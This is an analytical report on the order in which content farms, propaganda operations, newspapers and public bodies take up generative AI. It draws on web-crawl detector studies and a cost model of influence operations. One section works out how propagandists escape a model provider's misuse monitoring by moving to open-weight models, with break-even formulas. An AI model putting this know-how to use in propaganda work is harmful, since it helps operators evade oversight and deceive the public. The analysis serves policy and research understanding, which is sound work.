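# Who Adopts Generative AI First, and What That Predicts About Misuse

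## The actors, and what it means to adopt first

Generative tools produce text, images, audio or video on request. Most people first encountered them through ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Text from language models, the software behind such chatbots, has since spread unevenly across the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages saved since 2019 by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It estimates that in August 2026 about 29.5% of pages on .com addresses contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share was 6.1% on .edu addresses, which belong almost entirely to American colleges and universities, and 5.8% on .gov addresses, which only American public bodies can hold. These figures include pages that a person wrote and a chatbot polished, as well as pages with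 no human author.

Adoption order is the sequence in which different kinds of actors reach a given level of generative AI use. If that order has a stable cause, it may help forecast who will misuse more capable AI systems, and roughly when. If it mostly reflects the age of websites or errors in AI-text detectors, it is of little use for forecasting.

### The actors

A content farm publishes large amounts of cheap material to earn advertising or search income. Before language models, freelancers on very low rates wrote the articles. Much of the money comes from programmatic advertising, in which software places ads with little regard to the quality of the site, so well-known brands end up paying for ads on pages they would never choose. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites and sells the data, keeps a running list of AI content farms. Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues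 give its four conditions in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*: AI produces a substantial portion of the content, humans exercise no significant oversight, an average reader could assume human journalists wrote it, and the site does not clearly disclose the AI. The list is hard to use for studying who adopts first because it includes only sites that use AI, so its growth cannot show what fraction of all content farms took up the tools.

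Search-optimised sites overlap with content farms but include many honest businesses. A roofer might publish twenty pages about leaks and gutters because each one is another chance to appear in search results. Spammers use the same tactic deceptively. Google treats any technique that deceives users or manipulates its search systems as web spam, and it has a separate rule against "scaled content abuse", the mass production of pages mainly to raise search rankings. Bulk email senders are also spammers, and they use a different channel but have much the same economics.

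Pink slime sites, named after a processed meat filler, are partisan or commercially backed sites that imitate local newspapers. The best-known network, Metric Media, runs more than 1,200 of them and, according to Columbia Journalism Review, relies heavily on cheap automated stories. It was using automation well before ChatGPT. *Micro-Targeted Pseudo-Local News* recounts that in 2019 reporters found about 450 linked sites that mixed algorithmically generated stories with conservative political content. Columbia Journalism Review also describes partisan local newsrooms where real reporters do solid work, though politics steers what they cover. Grouping these newsrooms with Metric Media would blur the comparison. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Pink Slime Never Went Away* (2025), Emily Bell, who directs Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, admits that researchers once wrongly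 expected low quality to keep such networks marginal.

Newspapers range from weeklies with a handful of staff to national titles with large newsrooms. Public institutions include government agencies, courts and universities. State propagandists run influence operations, which are covert, organised attempts to sway public opinion. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DC Weekly, a site that was part of a Russian operation. It posed as an American news outlet and listed fictional journalists on its staff.

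A single site can fall into several of these groups. NewsGuard (2026) has tied 358 of the AI content farms on its list to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation whose pages look like local newspapers in the United States and Europe.

### Two explanations and their rivals

One explanation for the adoption order is that actors have different cost structures, meaning what they pay per item for labour, computing and checking, what they pay in fixed costs, and how their income depends on volume. An actor gains from a generative tool when it saves more on labour per item than it spends on computing, checking and mistakes. A content farm saves labour on every page and can earn from every page. It can also skip most of the checking because its quality bar, the lowest quality that still serves its purpose, is low. A tax office, by contrast, earns nothing from an extra page and has to get each one right.

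The other explanation is reputational exposure, meaning the trust, readers, advertisers or standing an actor would lose if its use of AI became known or went wrong. A national newspaper depends on its reputation, but DC Weekly's name was worth very little to its owners. Wack and colleagues note that after the BBC exposed the site in December 2023, the same campaign quickly put up several near-copies under other titles.

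Both motives appear within the newspaper industry. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, point out that some owners regard AI as a risk to their reputation while others stress savings and efficiency. The two explanations are hard to test separately because they usually predict the same thing, since actors who depend on volume tend to have little reputation to lose. Hobby blogs might be one of the few exceptions, because their owners pay no wages and have little reputation either. He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, looked for websites consisting mostly of machine-generated prose and found that personal and organisational sites were rarely among them. They suggest that the owners either feared for their reputation or had no incentive. Lack of incentive seems the likelier reason for an unknown hobbyist,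 though it could easily be reputation for a charity, which they put in the same category.

Several other differences between actors could produce the same order without either explanation being true.

Site age is probably the most serious problem. Old institutions have many pages that were published before language models could have written them. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in a July 2026 sample, but on over a third of the pages published after ChatGPT's release. The first figure is a stock share, a fraction of all existing pages, and the second is a flow share, a fraction of newly published ones. Almost all the pages on a commercial site that opened in 2025 are new, so its share of AI text is close to a flow share. In He and Govindan's sample,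 machine text dominated 2.0% of the sites whose pages first appeared in the archive in the second half of 2022, and 25.0% of those whose pages first appeared in the first half of 2025.

Staffing and cost are related but separate reasons to adopt. A county paper with two reporters may use a chatbot for the weather report because nobody is free to write it, regardless of which is cheaper. Technical skill would, if anything, predict that universities adopt early and plumbers late, the reverse of the observed order. Skill is also no longer much of a barrier, since commercial website builders now generate a whole site from a short description.

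AI use varies with language, but not in a consistent direction. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8% of English-only pages contained AI text in August 2026, against 17.0% of pages with no English. In American newspapers the pattern is reversed. Russell and colleagues flagged 8.0% of English articles and 31.0% of articles in other languages, mostly Spanish, and they suspect that bilingual local outlets rely on automation, including translation. AI use also varies with the kind of text. In the same newspapers, weather stories had the highest average AI score of any topic, 27.7%, while reports on conflict and war averaged 4.3%. Weather stories turn tables of numbers into sentences, and an actor that publishes many of them will look like an early adopter for that reason alone.

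Visokay and colleagues tested some of these alternative explanations. When they adjusted the data so that every type of address had the same mix of languages, page lengths and positions in the web's network of links, the gap between .com and .gov narrowed only from 23.6 percentage points to 18.9. They did not adjust for the age of the pages or the kind of text, so those two explanations remain possible.

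### Three measures of "first"

"First" can refer to the date an actor first used a generative tool, its share of AI text at a fixed date, or how fast that share grows. These measures can rank actors differently. Suppose a small newspaper starts using a chatbot for weather reports in March 2023, and a coupon site starts using one in June 2024. The newspaper is first by date, but the coupon site could later have a larger share of AI text, or a share that grows faster.

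| | Gazette | Coupon site |
|---|---|---|
| First AI-written page | March 2023 | June 2024 |
| AI share, January 2025 | 10% | 1% |
| AI share, January 2026 | 12% | 9% |
| Growth over the year | 2 points | 8 points |

The Gazette used generative AI first and had the larger share in January 2026, but the coupon site's share is growing much faster. If both keep growing at their current pace, the coupon site will have the larger share by January 2027, 17% against 14%. Which one adopts first also depends on the share that counts as adoption. The Gazette reaches 5% first, but the coupon site reaches 15% about nine months before the Gazette does.

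Visokay and colleagues compared bilingual pages, which contain English and at least one other language, with pages that contain no English. In January 2025 the bilingual pages were 3.7 points behind. They then gained 9.2 points a year, compared with 4.8 for the others, and by August 2026 they were 3.2 points ahead. A researcher who stopped collecting data in early 2025 would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order for the following year.

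The date of first use is the hardest of the three to observe, since almost nobody announces it. DC Weekly is a rare case where the date can be observed. Wack and colleagues traced every story the site published before 20 September 2023 to an original that its operators had copied nearly word for word. From that day the wording was new, though the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories elsewhere, and one article carried a leftover notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. For nearly every other actor, the only evidence is detectors' estimates of the share of content that was AI-generated at particular dates.

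### How detectors work, and why rare things are hard to count

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Pangram, a commercial detector, is a classifier trained on large numbers of texts labelled "human" or "AI" to recognize statistical differences in word choice and sentence structure. Pew used a free version, Open Pangram. Binoculars, another free detector, needs no labelled examples. It uses a pair of language models to compute how improbable each word is, given the words before it. Machine text tends to consist of probable words. Because an odd subject makes any text look improbable, Binoculars divides the text's score by the score a model's own predictions would receive at the same points. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text.

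The method can wrongly flag human writing that a language model predicts easily. One of the old, human-made sites that He and Govindan misclassified hosts the Bible, which is so common in training data that a model assigns a high probability to nearly every next word.

Whoever runs a detector also has to choose a cut-off. A stricter one raises fewer false alarms but misses more AI text. On a standard benchmark, lowering Binoculars' false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% raised the share of AI text it missed from 20% to 27%. A 1% false-alarm rate does little harm where AI text is common, but it matters where AI text is rare. He and Govindan give an example with 10,000 websites, of which AI wrote 500. A detector that catches all 500 but also flags 1% of the 9,500 human-made sites wrongly flags 95, so about one in six of the 595 flagged sites is human-made.

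More generally, let p be the true share of AI-written sites, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false-alarm rate. Then the wrong flags, as a fraction of all flags, come to

f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + sp].

With f at 1% and s at 100%, false alarms make up about 3% of flagged sites when AI wrote a quarter of all sites, and about half when it wrote one in a hundred. False alarms therefore distort results most in the early months after a tool's release and among the slowest adopters, where a study of adoption order needs precision. Bestvater and colleagues flagged 0.76% of the .gov pages in their early 2026 sample, or about five of 669. In their early 2021 sample, from before ChatGPT existed, they flagged two of 445. Nobody could tell adoption from error using those two samples alone.

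Anyone who knows the error rates can correct for them. If the detector flags a share q of all sites, the true share is (q − f) / (s − f); in the example, (5.95% − 1%) / (100% − 1%) gives the true 5%. But f varies with the kind of page. Visokay and colleagues measured it on pages from before 2022, when practically every flag had to be a false alarm, and Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of English-only pages but 28.5% of bilingual ones. An uncorrected count would have suggested heavy AI use on bilingual pages when hardly anyone had the technology. Their model therefore estimates separate error rates by language, page length, type of address and position in the link network.

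Misses can also distort the order, and they are harder to fix. In tests on 2026 models, He and Govindan's method, which uses Binoculars, missed every site written by GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, but only between 0% and 29% of the sites written by each of three Chinese models, MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. If careful organisations pay for the strongest models and content farms use cheap ones, a free detector will exaggerate the gap between them. The commercial detector Pangram caught all 67 of the newest test sites that Binoculars had missed, but He and Govindan estimate that it would cost over 300 times as much to run across the web.

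### Adoption and misuse

Adoption means only that an actor uses the tool, while misuse means using it to deceive or harm people, so a high AI share is not evidence of misuse. Plumbing contractors are among the businesses that He and Govindan found on machine-written sites, many of which amount to a digital business card with an appointment form. If a chatbot's advice about blocked drains is sound, it does readers no harm. But in October 2025, an AI content farm called "News 24" reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to drop its Super Bowl sponsorship if the rapper Bad Bunny performed at halftime. Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl. The story ran beside advertisements for Expedia and AT&T, according to NewsGuard. It misled readers whether a person invented it or a model did and nobody checked.

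Google's guidance separates acceptable from unacceptable uses of generative AI by their purpose. It calls the technology useful for researching a topic and adding structure to original content, but warns that using it to generate many pages without adding value may break the spam rules. Those rules apply to worthless mass-produced content "no matter how it's created", so a site full of worthless hand-written pages breaks them too. NewsGuard's conditions put more weight on disguise. An accurate article under an invented byline could count towards a site's inclusion on its list and still be of some use to readers, so even a list of AI content farms is an imperfect list of misusers.

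Misuse can also come before adoption. DC Weekly was filling its pages with copied articles before it used AI. It took them from The Gateway Pundit, an American hyperpartisan site, and from the Russian state broadcaster RT. Its operators already had the motive and the audience, and the language model gave them a better way to produce copy.

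## What a cost model predicts about who adopts

DC Weekly's operators don't publish their financial accounts, and neither do most content farms. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) uses scattered press reports to estimate how much a propagandist would save by having a language model do the writing. It focuses on short social media posts and counts only the cost of producing them, but the same arithmetic applies to anyone who pays people to write.

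### The condition for saving money

Suppose a propagandist pays writers w dollars an hour and each writes L posts an hour. A post then costs w/L. If a language model did the whole job alone, a post would cost only IC, the price of computing, which is usually a fraction of a cent. But Musser doubted that many operators would leave a 2023 model unsupervised. More realistically, a worker prompts the model, reads the drafts and posts the usable ones.

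Two more quantities describe that worker. The speed-up α is how many times faster the worker can obtain and review a draft than write a post from nothing. The usable share p is the fraction of drafts good enough to post, perhaps after a light edit. (It has nothing to do with the p in the detector formula above.) The worker gets through αL drafts an hour, so each draft costs w/(αL) in wages plus IC in computing. Each published post takes 1/p drafts on average, or four drafts if p is 25%. The worker and the model together are cheaper than a writer working alone when

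(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L.

Computing costs so little compared with wages that IC hardly matters. If we drop it and divide both sides of the inequality by w/L, we get 1/(αp) < 1, or α > 1/p. If reviewing is five times as fast as writing (α = 5), the operator can throw away four drafts in five and still break even.

This shorter condition does not depend on the wage. A troll farm paying $2 an hour and a law firm paying $200 break even at the same usable share, provided α is the same for both. Above that share, the wage affects only how many dollars they save.

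### Where the estimates come from

The figures for w and L come from reporting on Russian troll farms, which pay people to post political messages under false identities. Job advertisements from 2014 and 2015 for the best-known one, the Internet Research Agency, imply pay of $2.86 to $9.53 an hour in 2022 dollars. In 2022 Cyber Front Z, apparently a related outfit, offered a journalist from the St Petersburg publication Fontanka a job at $1.41 to $2.78 an hour. Its staff had to write 200 comments a shift, or 20 to 25 an hour, while the Internet Research Agency's Twitter staff had a quota of five or six tweets an hour. Musser drew wages and output at random from these ranges and found an average cost of $0.44 a post, ranging from $0.06 to $1.91.

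More recent pay looks higher. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, a reporter for the newspaper Ziarul de Gardă went undercover in InfoLider, a pro-Russian network of paid posters. The paper's *Kremlin’s Digital Army (II)* reports that a recruiter offered 3,000 lei a month for 81 to 100 posts. Adnkronos' *Moldova, BBC discovers network offering money in exchange for posts* (2025), which summarizes a BBC investigation into the same kind of work, puts that sum at almost 200 euros, so a post earned roughly two euros. The reporter received $70 for a month in which the network approved 26 of her links, or about $2.70 each. That is six times Musser's average, but the posts included videos, and the money also paid for running a believable personal account and following instructions in regular group calls.

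Musser's model treats the operator and the writer as one actor, which is wrong for piecework. The recruits in the BBC's investigation learned to write posts with ChatGPT, though their trainers also warned them against posts that looked "unnatural". InfoLider paid by the post, so a recruit who wrote faster with a chatbot kept the time saved. The operator would gain only by cutting the rate or raising the quota, but in June 2025 a curator announced that pay would rise by about 20%. A freelancer may therefore have adopted AI well before the site or campaign that buys the copy.

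The estimate of α is the weakest. Musser had no data on propagandists, so the estimate used studies of programmers working with code-completion tools, which implied that reviewing was between 2 and 10 times as fast as writing.

### A worked example

Suppose that writing a text by hand costs $0.44 in wages (w/L), that reviewing a draft is five times as fast as writing one (α = 5), and that generating a draft costs $0.01 in computing (IC). Review then costs $0.088 in wages, which brings the cost of each draft to $0.098. If a fraction p of drafts is usable, each usable text costs $0.098/p, which is less than $0.44 when p is above about 0.22.

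| Usable share p | Cost per published post | Change from $0.44 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.49 | 11% dearer |
| 25% | $0.39 | 11% cheaper |
| 50% | $0.20 | 55% cheaper |
| 75% | $0.13 | 70% cheaper |
| 90% | $0.11 | 75% cheaper |
| 100% | $0.10 | 78% cheaper |

Most of the savings come before p reaches 50%. Above 75%, a better model saves only another one to three cents per post. An operator with these costs has good reason to switch soon after an adequate model appears, but little reason to pay for a better one later.

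Musser ran the calculation 10,000 times with random inputs. The break-even usable share averaged 25%, and 95% of the runs fell between 12% and 51%. Nearly all of that spread came from uncertainty about α. Savings reached about 70% for a highly reliable model. Over a campaign of ten million tweets, a model with a usable share of 75% would save about $3 million, though the plausible range runs from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Ten million tweets is a realistic number for a state. Musser estimated about 17 million each for Serbia and Saudi Arabia and 15 million for Turkey, using data Twitter released on campaigns it had removed between 2018 and 2021.

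The usable share was probably above 25% even before ChatGPT. Musser cites an experiment in which GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, wrote 18 propaganda articles and the researchers found only two of them off the point. Musser concedes that this is a low standard for "usable". But Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reports that readers found GPT-3's articles nearly as persuasive as real propaganda, and at least as persuasive once a person had edited the prompts and picked the best results.

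If so, the cost condition already held in 2021, when OpenAI opened GPT-3 to the public without a waiting list, yet DC Weekly did not switch until September 2023. Musser offers a likely explanation from the history of deepfakes. Analysts expected Russia to produce these faked videos and images in bulk from about 2018, but they remained a minor tool until image generators became easy to use. Ease of use seems to have affected the timing of adoption more than cost did, at least for propagandists.

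### Monitoring and open-weight alternatives

A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse and close accounts. Musser represents this with λ, the chance that the company catches the operator on any one draft, and P, the cost of getting back in with a new account. Getting back in takes half an hour to two hours of a worker's time, so P averages $6.84. Monitoring adds an average of λ × P to the cost of each draft.

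If the operator's only alternative is to write by hand, monitoring has to be very good to matter. With a usable share of 75%, the company would have to catch about 4% of drafts to make the operator give up. At that rate, it would close an account after 25 drafts on average. Monitoring that catches less than 0.1% of drafts makes almost no difference.

An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run out of its maker's sight, changes the sum. The operator now leaves the hosted model as soon as λ × P exceeds the extra review cost that a weaker model causes:

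λP > (w/(αL) + IC) × (p₁ − p₂)/p₂,

where p₁ is the hosted model's usable share and p₂ the open-weight model's. With the costs in the example, p₁ = 75% and p₂ = 70%, the right-hand side is 0.7 cents. At $6.84 a ban, catching one draft in a thousand is enough to make the operator switch. In a plain-language summary for CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Musser put the figure at roughly 1% for the models of 2023.

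Monitoring therefore drives the operator to another model long before it drives them back to writing by hand, and it can never cost them more than the difference in cost between the two models. In the example that difference is about 0.9 cents a post, or some $93,000 over ten million posts. Musser estimates a ceiling of under $250,000 for an open-weight model that is 90% as good as the hosted one. (Musser also lists a ceiling of $740,000 for the 75% and 70% pair, which is hard to reconcile with the formula.) Ordinary companies seem slow to switch. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that only 3.6% of businesses that use Ramp, a corporate spending platform, use open-source or Chinese models. These businesses have no bans to avoid, so their behaviour is weak evidence about propagandists.

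Musser also asked whether a state should train its own model. Suppose $600 of extra training brings an open-weight model to a usable share of 85%, and $4.6 million, an outside estimate of what GPT-3 cost to train, buys a model that never fails. The expensive model saves money only above about 410 million posts (range 82 million to 1.1 billion). One academic estimate is that the Chinese government fabricates 448 million social media comments a year, but scattered officials write them, and no single office would recover the cost. Better open-weight models would also probably appear before the state recovered it.

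### Token prices since 2023

Companies charge for language models by the token, a chunk of text somewhat shorter than a word. Musser assumed 40 tokens a post and used GPT-4's price of $60 per million output tokens, which gives $0.0024 a post. OpenAI's *Pricing* still listed GPT-4 at that price in 2026. On a later OpenAI price list, a million output tokens cost $50 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.50 with the small GPT-6 Luna, so a post costs about $0.002 with Astra or $0.00002 with Luna, not counting the prompt.

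The price of an adequate model has fallen sharply, though the price of the strongest model has hardly changed. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated from data up to early 2025 that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year on other benchmarks and performance levels. The average price paid by businesses in Ramp's data fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to $0.68 in September, partly because they moved to cheaper models.

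Even setting IC to zero only moves the worked example's break-even point from 22% to 20%, because wages were nearly the whole cost. Cheap tokens matter more when nobody reviews the drafts. The Social Design Agency, a Russian propaganda contractor, claimed in leaked files that its bots posted 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024. VSquare, an investigative outlet, found only eight "commentators" and one bot-farm operator on its staff. Human writers would have cost about $15 million at $0.44 per comment. Generating every comment separately with a model would have cost about $81,000 at GPT-4's old price and under $700 with GPT-6 Luna.

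Cheap tokens can also raise p. Suppose only a quarter of drafts are usable. If drafts succeed or fail independently, a batch of ten contains at least one usable draft 94% of the time, and ten short drafts from GPT-6 Luna cost a fiftieth of a cent. If a second model can reliably pick the best draft from each batch, 94% of the drafts that reach the human reviewer will be usable, instead of 25%. That is a big assumption, but if it holds, the saving rises from 11% to about 75% with no improvement in the underlying model.

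### Wages, volume and the quality bar

If wages alone determined adoption, the employers of the best-paid writers would adopt first. With α still at 5 and p at 90%, replacing the $0.44 post with a $440 feature article raises the saving from 33 cents to about $340. National newspapers would then be the first to adopt and content farms among the last, which is almost the reverse of the observed order.

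The error is keeping α and p the same for everyone. The usable share depends on the quality bar as much as on the model. A content farm can use a bland article with one invented detail, but a newspaper can't. The speed-up varies too, since a reviewer who must call the people quoted in a draft is not much faster than a reporter. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Content farm | Local paper | National paper |
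|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a human-written item | $12 | $120 | $900 |
| Review speed-up α | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Usable share p | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Cost of an item with AI | $3 | $60 | $600 |
| Saving per item | $9 | $60 | $300 |

The farm saves the fewest dollars per item but the largest share of its costs, 75% compared with 50% and 33% for the other two. Writing is also most of what a farm pays for. The farm can also publish more, because a page that will earn $5 becomes profitable when the text costs $3 to generate instead of $12 to write. Musser holds the length of the campaign fixed, so the model leaves out this growth, which probably accounts for much of the AI text on commercial sites.

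The quality bar also affects when each organization adopts. If an older, weaker model gave the farm a usable share of 25% and the two newspapers 15%, the farm would still save $2.40 a page, while both papers would lose money on every item. The farm would therefore adopt one model generation earlier, even though it has the least to gain per item.

### Adding the cost of exposure

In the table, the national paper still adopts, and it saves more per item than any other actor. Musser's model leaves out the risk that readers find out, so this reference adds a term for it. Let q be the chance that publishing one AI-written item leads to damaging exposure, and D the loss if it does. An actor adopts if the saving per item exceeds q × D.

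Suppose q is 0.1% for everyone, again an invented figure. The content farm saves $9 an item and has no reputation to lose, so it adopts. The local paper would lose $20,000 in a scandal, so its expected loss is 0.1% × $20,000 = $20 an item. That is well below the $60 it saves, so it also adopts. The national paper would lose $2 million, so its expected loss is $2,000 an item against a saving of $300, and it does not adopt. If it published a thousand AI-written articles a year anyway, it would save $300,000 and could expect about one $2 million scandal.

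The term has the same form as Musser's λ × P, a small chance of detection times a penalty. But the company that hosts the model can catch any draft, including those that readers never see because the actor doesn't publish them.

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) reaches nearly the same condition with a model in which creators on a platform choose between AI and their own work, and a detector labels some of the AI content. Audiences mark down labelled work, more heavily in fields that prize authenticity, so creators in those fields keep working by hand and the others adopt. The condition for adopting can be rearranged to require that the cost saving, less any loss of quality, exceed the chance of detection times the income lost to the label. The potential loss is different, because a label reduces the value of one item, whereas a scandal at a newspaper affects everything it publishes.

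An actor can also decide item by item whether to automate. A national newspaper might save only $20 by automating a weather report, but if the chance of a scandal is one in a million, the expected loss is $2, so the newspaper automates it. This fits Russell and colleagues' finding that AI scores were high for weather stories and low for reports on war.

### How the order could change

The condition separates actors who adopt from those who do not. Actors adopt in sequence only when something in the condition changes. Each cell below compares the saving per item with the expected loss, starting from the invented figures above.

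| | Content farm | Local paper | National paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $9 v $0: adopts | $60 v $20: adopts | $300 v $2,000: stays out |
| Every draft usable (p = 100%) | $9.60 v $0: adopts | $90 v $20: adopts | $600 v $2,000: stays out |
| $100 more checking, q = 0.005% | not worth paying | not worth paying | $200 v $100: adopts |
| Norms relax, D falls by 90% | $9 v $0: adopts | $60 v $2: adopts | $300 v $200: adopts |
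| Better detectors, q = 0.5% | $9 v $0: adopts | $60 v $100: stops | $300 v $10,000: stays out |

Better drafts alone would not lead the national paper to adopt AI. Even if AI articles were free and needed no review, the paper would save $900 an item against an expected loss of $2,000. In the creators' model, everyone adopts once AI quality is high enough, because the penalty never exceeds the item's value. The national paper would adopt better models mainly if they lowered q, for example by producing fewer invented quotations. Extra checking also lowers q, but it is worth paying for only when the saving per item is large. A well-staffed newsroom may eventually adopt this way, later than the others and with more supervision.

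Readers could instead become less forgiving. If that raised the local paper's possible loss from $20,000 to $80,000, its expected loss would reach $80 and it would stop using AI. Small papers are the least stable adopters in this model because a modest change in either number reverses their decision.

The farm's expected loss is not exactly zero, because a search engine can remove a site from its results and a site has some resale value. With $5,000 at stake, the expected loss would be $5 an item, still below $9, but at q = 0.5% it would be $25 and the farm should stop. This applies only if the operator would actually lose the $5,000. An operator who can open a near-copy under another name, as DC Weekly's did, loses little more than the cost of a new address. The actual size of these penalties, for farms and for newspapers, would have to be measured.

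### What the model leaves out

A cheap post is useful only if people see it. Musser warns that maintaining a network of accounts often costs more than writing the posts, and may cost far more. Bare accounts are cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* tracks the grey market in the text-message verifications needed to register fake accounts. Between July 2024 and July 2025, a verification cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.08 in Russia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo identification.

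Building an audience costs more than verifying accounts. *Paid to post* (2025), by DFRLab, a research group that investigates online manipulation, traced 28,708 InfoLider posts to 253 accounts, or about 113 posts per account. At that rate, an American verification adds a fifth of a cent to each post. But InfoLider's curators spent July and August 2025 gathering followers, aiming for 1,000 to 1,500 Facebook friends each, and the platforms had removed most of the accounts by the time DFRLab published. A chatbot saves some of the writing but little of the work of gathering followers, which the operator has to pay for again each time platforms remove the accounts.

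The baseline of $0.44 is also too high for some actors. The Cambridge page cites a 2022 study in which about ten euros bought 200 fake comments, or five cents each including posting. Having a worker review drafts at $0.098 each costs more than that, so only full automation would save such an operator money. DC Weekly's operators copied articles at almost no cost, so wages gave them no reason to switch to generative AI. They may have switched because they wanted text that a search for copied phrases would not catch. Musser's model counts savings but not quality, and Musser notes that pasted text and clumsy translations have often exposed campaigns.

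Organisations do not always choose the cheapest method either. According to the cost model, even fairly small campaigns should adapt their own open-weight model. In early 2023, however, networks of Twitter accounts were posting ChatGPT's stock refusal messages, which suggests that their operators had used the most convenient tool without reading the results. Musser also speculates that some propaganda offices reward managers for the size of their staff, which would give those managers a reason to avoid a tool that shrinks it.

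The model also gives every extra post the same value, although people have limited time to read. InfoLider's posts collected about 55.4 million views, about 1,900 each, but ten times as many posts to the same Moldovan audience would not have brought ten times the views. Content farms face a similar limit because a results page holds a limited number of links. If every farm triples its output, the average page earns less, which offsets part of the $9 saving. InfoLider's curators seem to have understood this. When a recruit asked whether more links would bring more money, they said that pay rose between 60 and 80 links a month, but that 140 was "too much" and would earn nothing extra.

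## Random samples of the web

The cost model used invented figures for content farms and newspapers. Random samples of web pages supply real figures, but only for AI use. A crawler records a page's text, address and links, but not what the owner pays writers or would lose in a scandal. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as whether the address ends in .com or .edu and how many other sites link to it.

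### How the largest sample works

Visokay and colleagues used all 71 snapshots that Common Crawl published between January 2019 and August 2026. A simple random sample would have included few pages from prominent sites, so they first ranked every site by PageRank, which scores a site by the number and importance of the sites that link to it. The score approximates the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend on the site.

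The researchers divided the ranking into six tiers. The top tier holds 0.001% of sites, about 900 per snapshot, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive, the European Union and the Financial Times. The two lowest tiers hold 99% of sites, including those of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. They took every top-tier site and random samples from the other tiers, about 72,000 pages per snapshot, and weighted the results so that each kind of page counted in proportion to its actual number.

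A page qualified if it had at least 500 characters of text, about 80 English words, after software removed menus and footers. About 58% of pages qualified. The sample excludes anything behind a login, so it covers little of social media.

To correct the detectors' results, the researchers needed to know how often each one raised false alarms and how often it missed AI text. They estimated false alarms from the 30 snapshots from before 2022. As a check, they ran the commercial Pangram 4 on 20,100 of those old pages. It flagged two, neither of them among the 1,593 that the free Open Pangram had flagged, so Open Pangram's flags were almost certainly mistakes. The researchers estimated misses from benchmarks of known AI text. On one benchmark, Open Pangram and Binoculars each caught about 72% of English AI text. On text that a person and a model had written together, Open Pangram caught 94% and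 Binoculars only 34%.

Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in recent snapshots, so the results depend mostly on Open Pangram.

An estimated 23.6% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. That interval is too narrow because it assumes the statistical model is correct. The model allows each detector's error rates to shift once, after 2021. Without that shift, the estimate is 27.7%, but the model fits the data much worse. When the researchers let the false-alarm rate vary freely between snapshots in a small pilot, the August 2026 estimate ranged from 9% to 22%. After 2021, a rise in flagged pages can mean more AI text or more false alarms, and the web pages alone are not enough to tell which.

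### Where the AI text is

The ranking of the tiers is much more certain than the overall share of pages with AI text. In the least-linked tier, 27.5% of pages contained AI text, compared with 11.6% in the most-linked tier. Giving every tier the same mix of languages, page lengths and domain types barely changed the gap (26.7% and 11.1%). The two lowest tiers held 70.5% of pages in August 2026 and accounted for 78.8% of the growth since December 2021.

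For each type of address, the table compares these estimates with the raw flags that Bestvater and colleagues counted on English pages in the first half of 2026.

| Address | Corrected share, August 2026 | With the same page mix | Raw flags, English pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | 26.4% | 9.4% |
| .org | 14.6% | 13.4% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 7.0% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 7.5% | 0.8% |

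The two studies' estimates of AI use differ by a factor of three or more, but in both, .com ranks first, .org second, and .edu and .gov far behind. The order was the same in every version of the Visokay model that allowed error rates to shift and AI use to change over time, with estimates ranging from 28.4% to 30.5% for .com and from 5.9% to 6.4% for .edu.

The language gap is less certain. The AI share was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English, a difference of 15.8 points, up from 0.6 in February 2023. But only Open Pangram scored the pages without English, and it detected 36% of the non-English AI text on the benchmark. The AI share for those pages ranges from 13.3% to 18.4%, depending on the version of the model.

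### How far .edu trails .com

By February to March 2024, .com had reached 7.0% and .edu 2.1%. By August 2026, .edu had reached only 6.1%, so it was at least 29 months behind .com at the 7% level. At its average pace between those dates, 1.6 points a year, .edu would reach 7% in early 2027, about three years after .com. The same calculation for .gov, which went from 2.5% to 5.8%, gives a lag of nearly three and a half years. Sites on .org, such as those of charities and clubs, are closer behind. In Bestvater and colleagues' raw counts, .org reached 4.6% in the first half of 2026, about 18 months after .com was at 4.7% in the second half of 2024.

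With the page mix held constant, .edu was already at 7.0% in August 2026, which would cut its lag to slightly under two and a half years. That adjusted figure is shaky because the combinations of language, length and PageRank tier found on .edu make up only 16.6% of the reference mix, and the model had to predict the rest.

The .com curve is climbing much faster than the .edu curve, having gained 22.5 points over the same 29 months, so universities are not simply following it three years late. If .edu kept adding 1.6 points a year, it would need another 14 years to reach the level .com had in August 2026. This is not a forecast, but it shows that a single number of months describes the gap only at one level.

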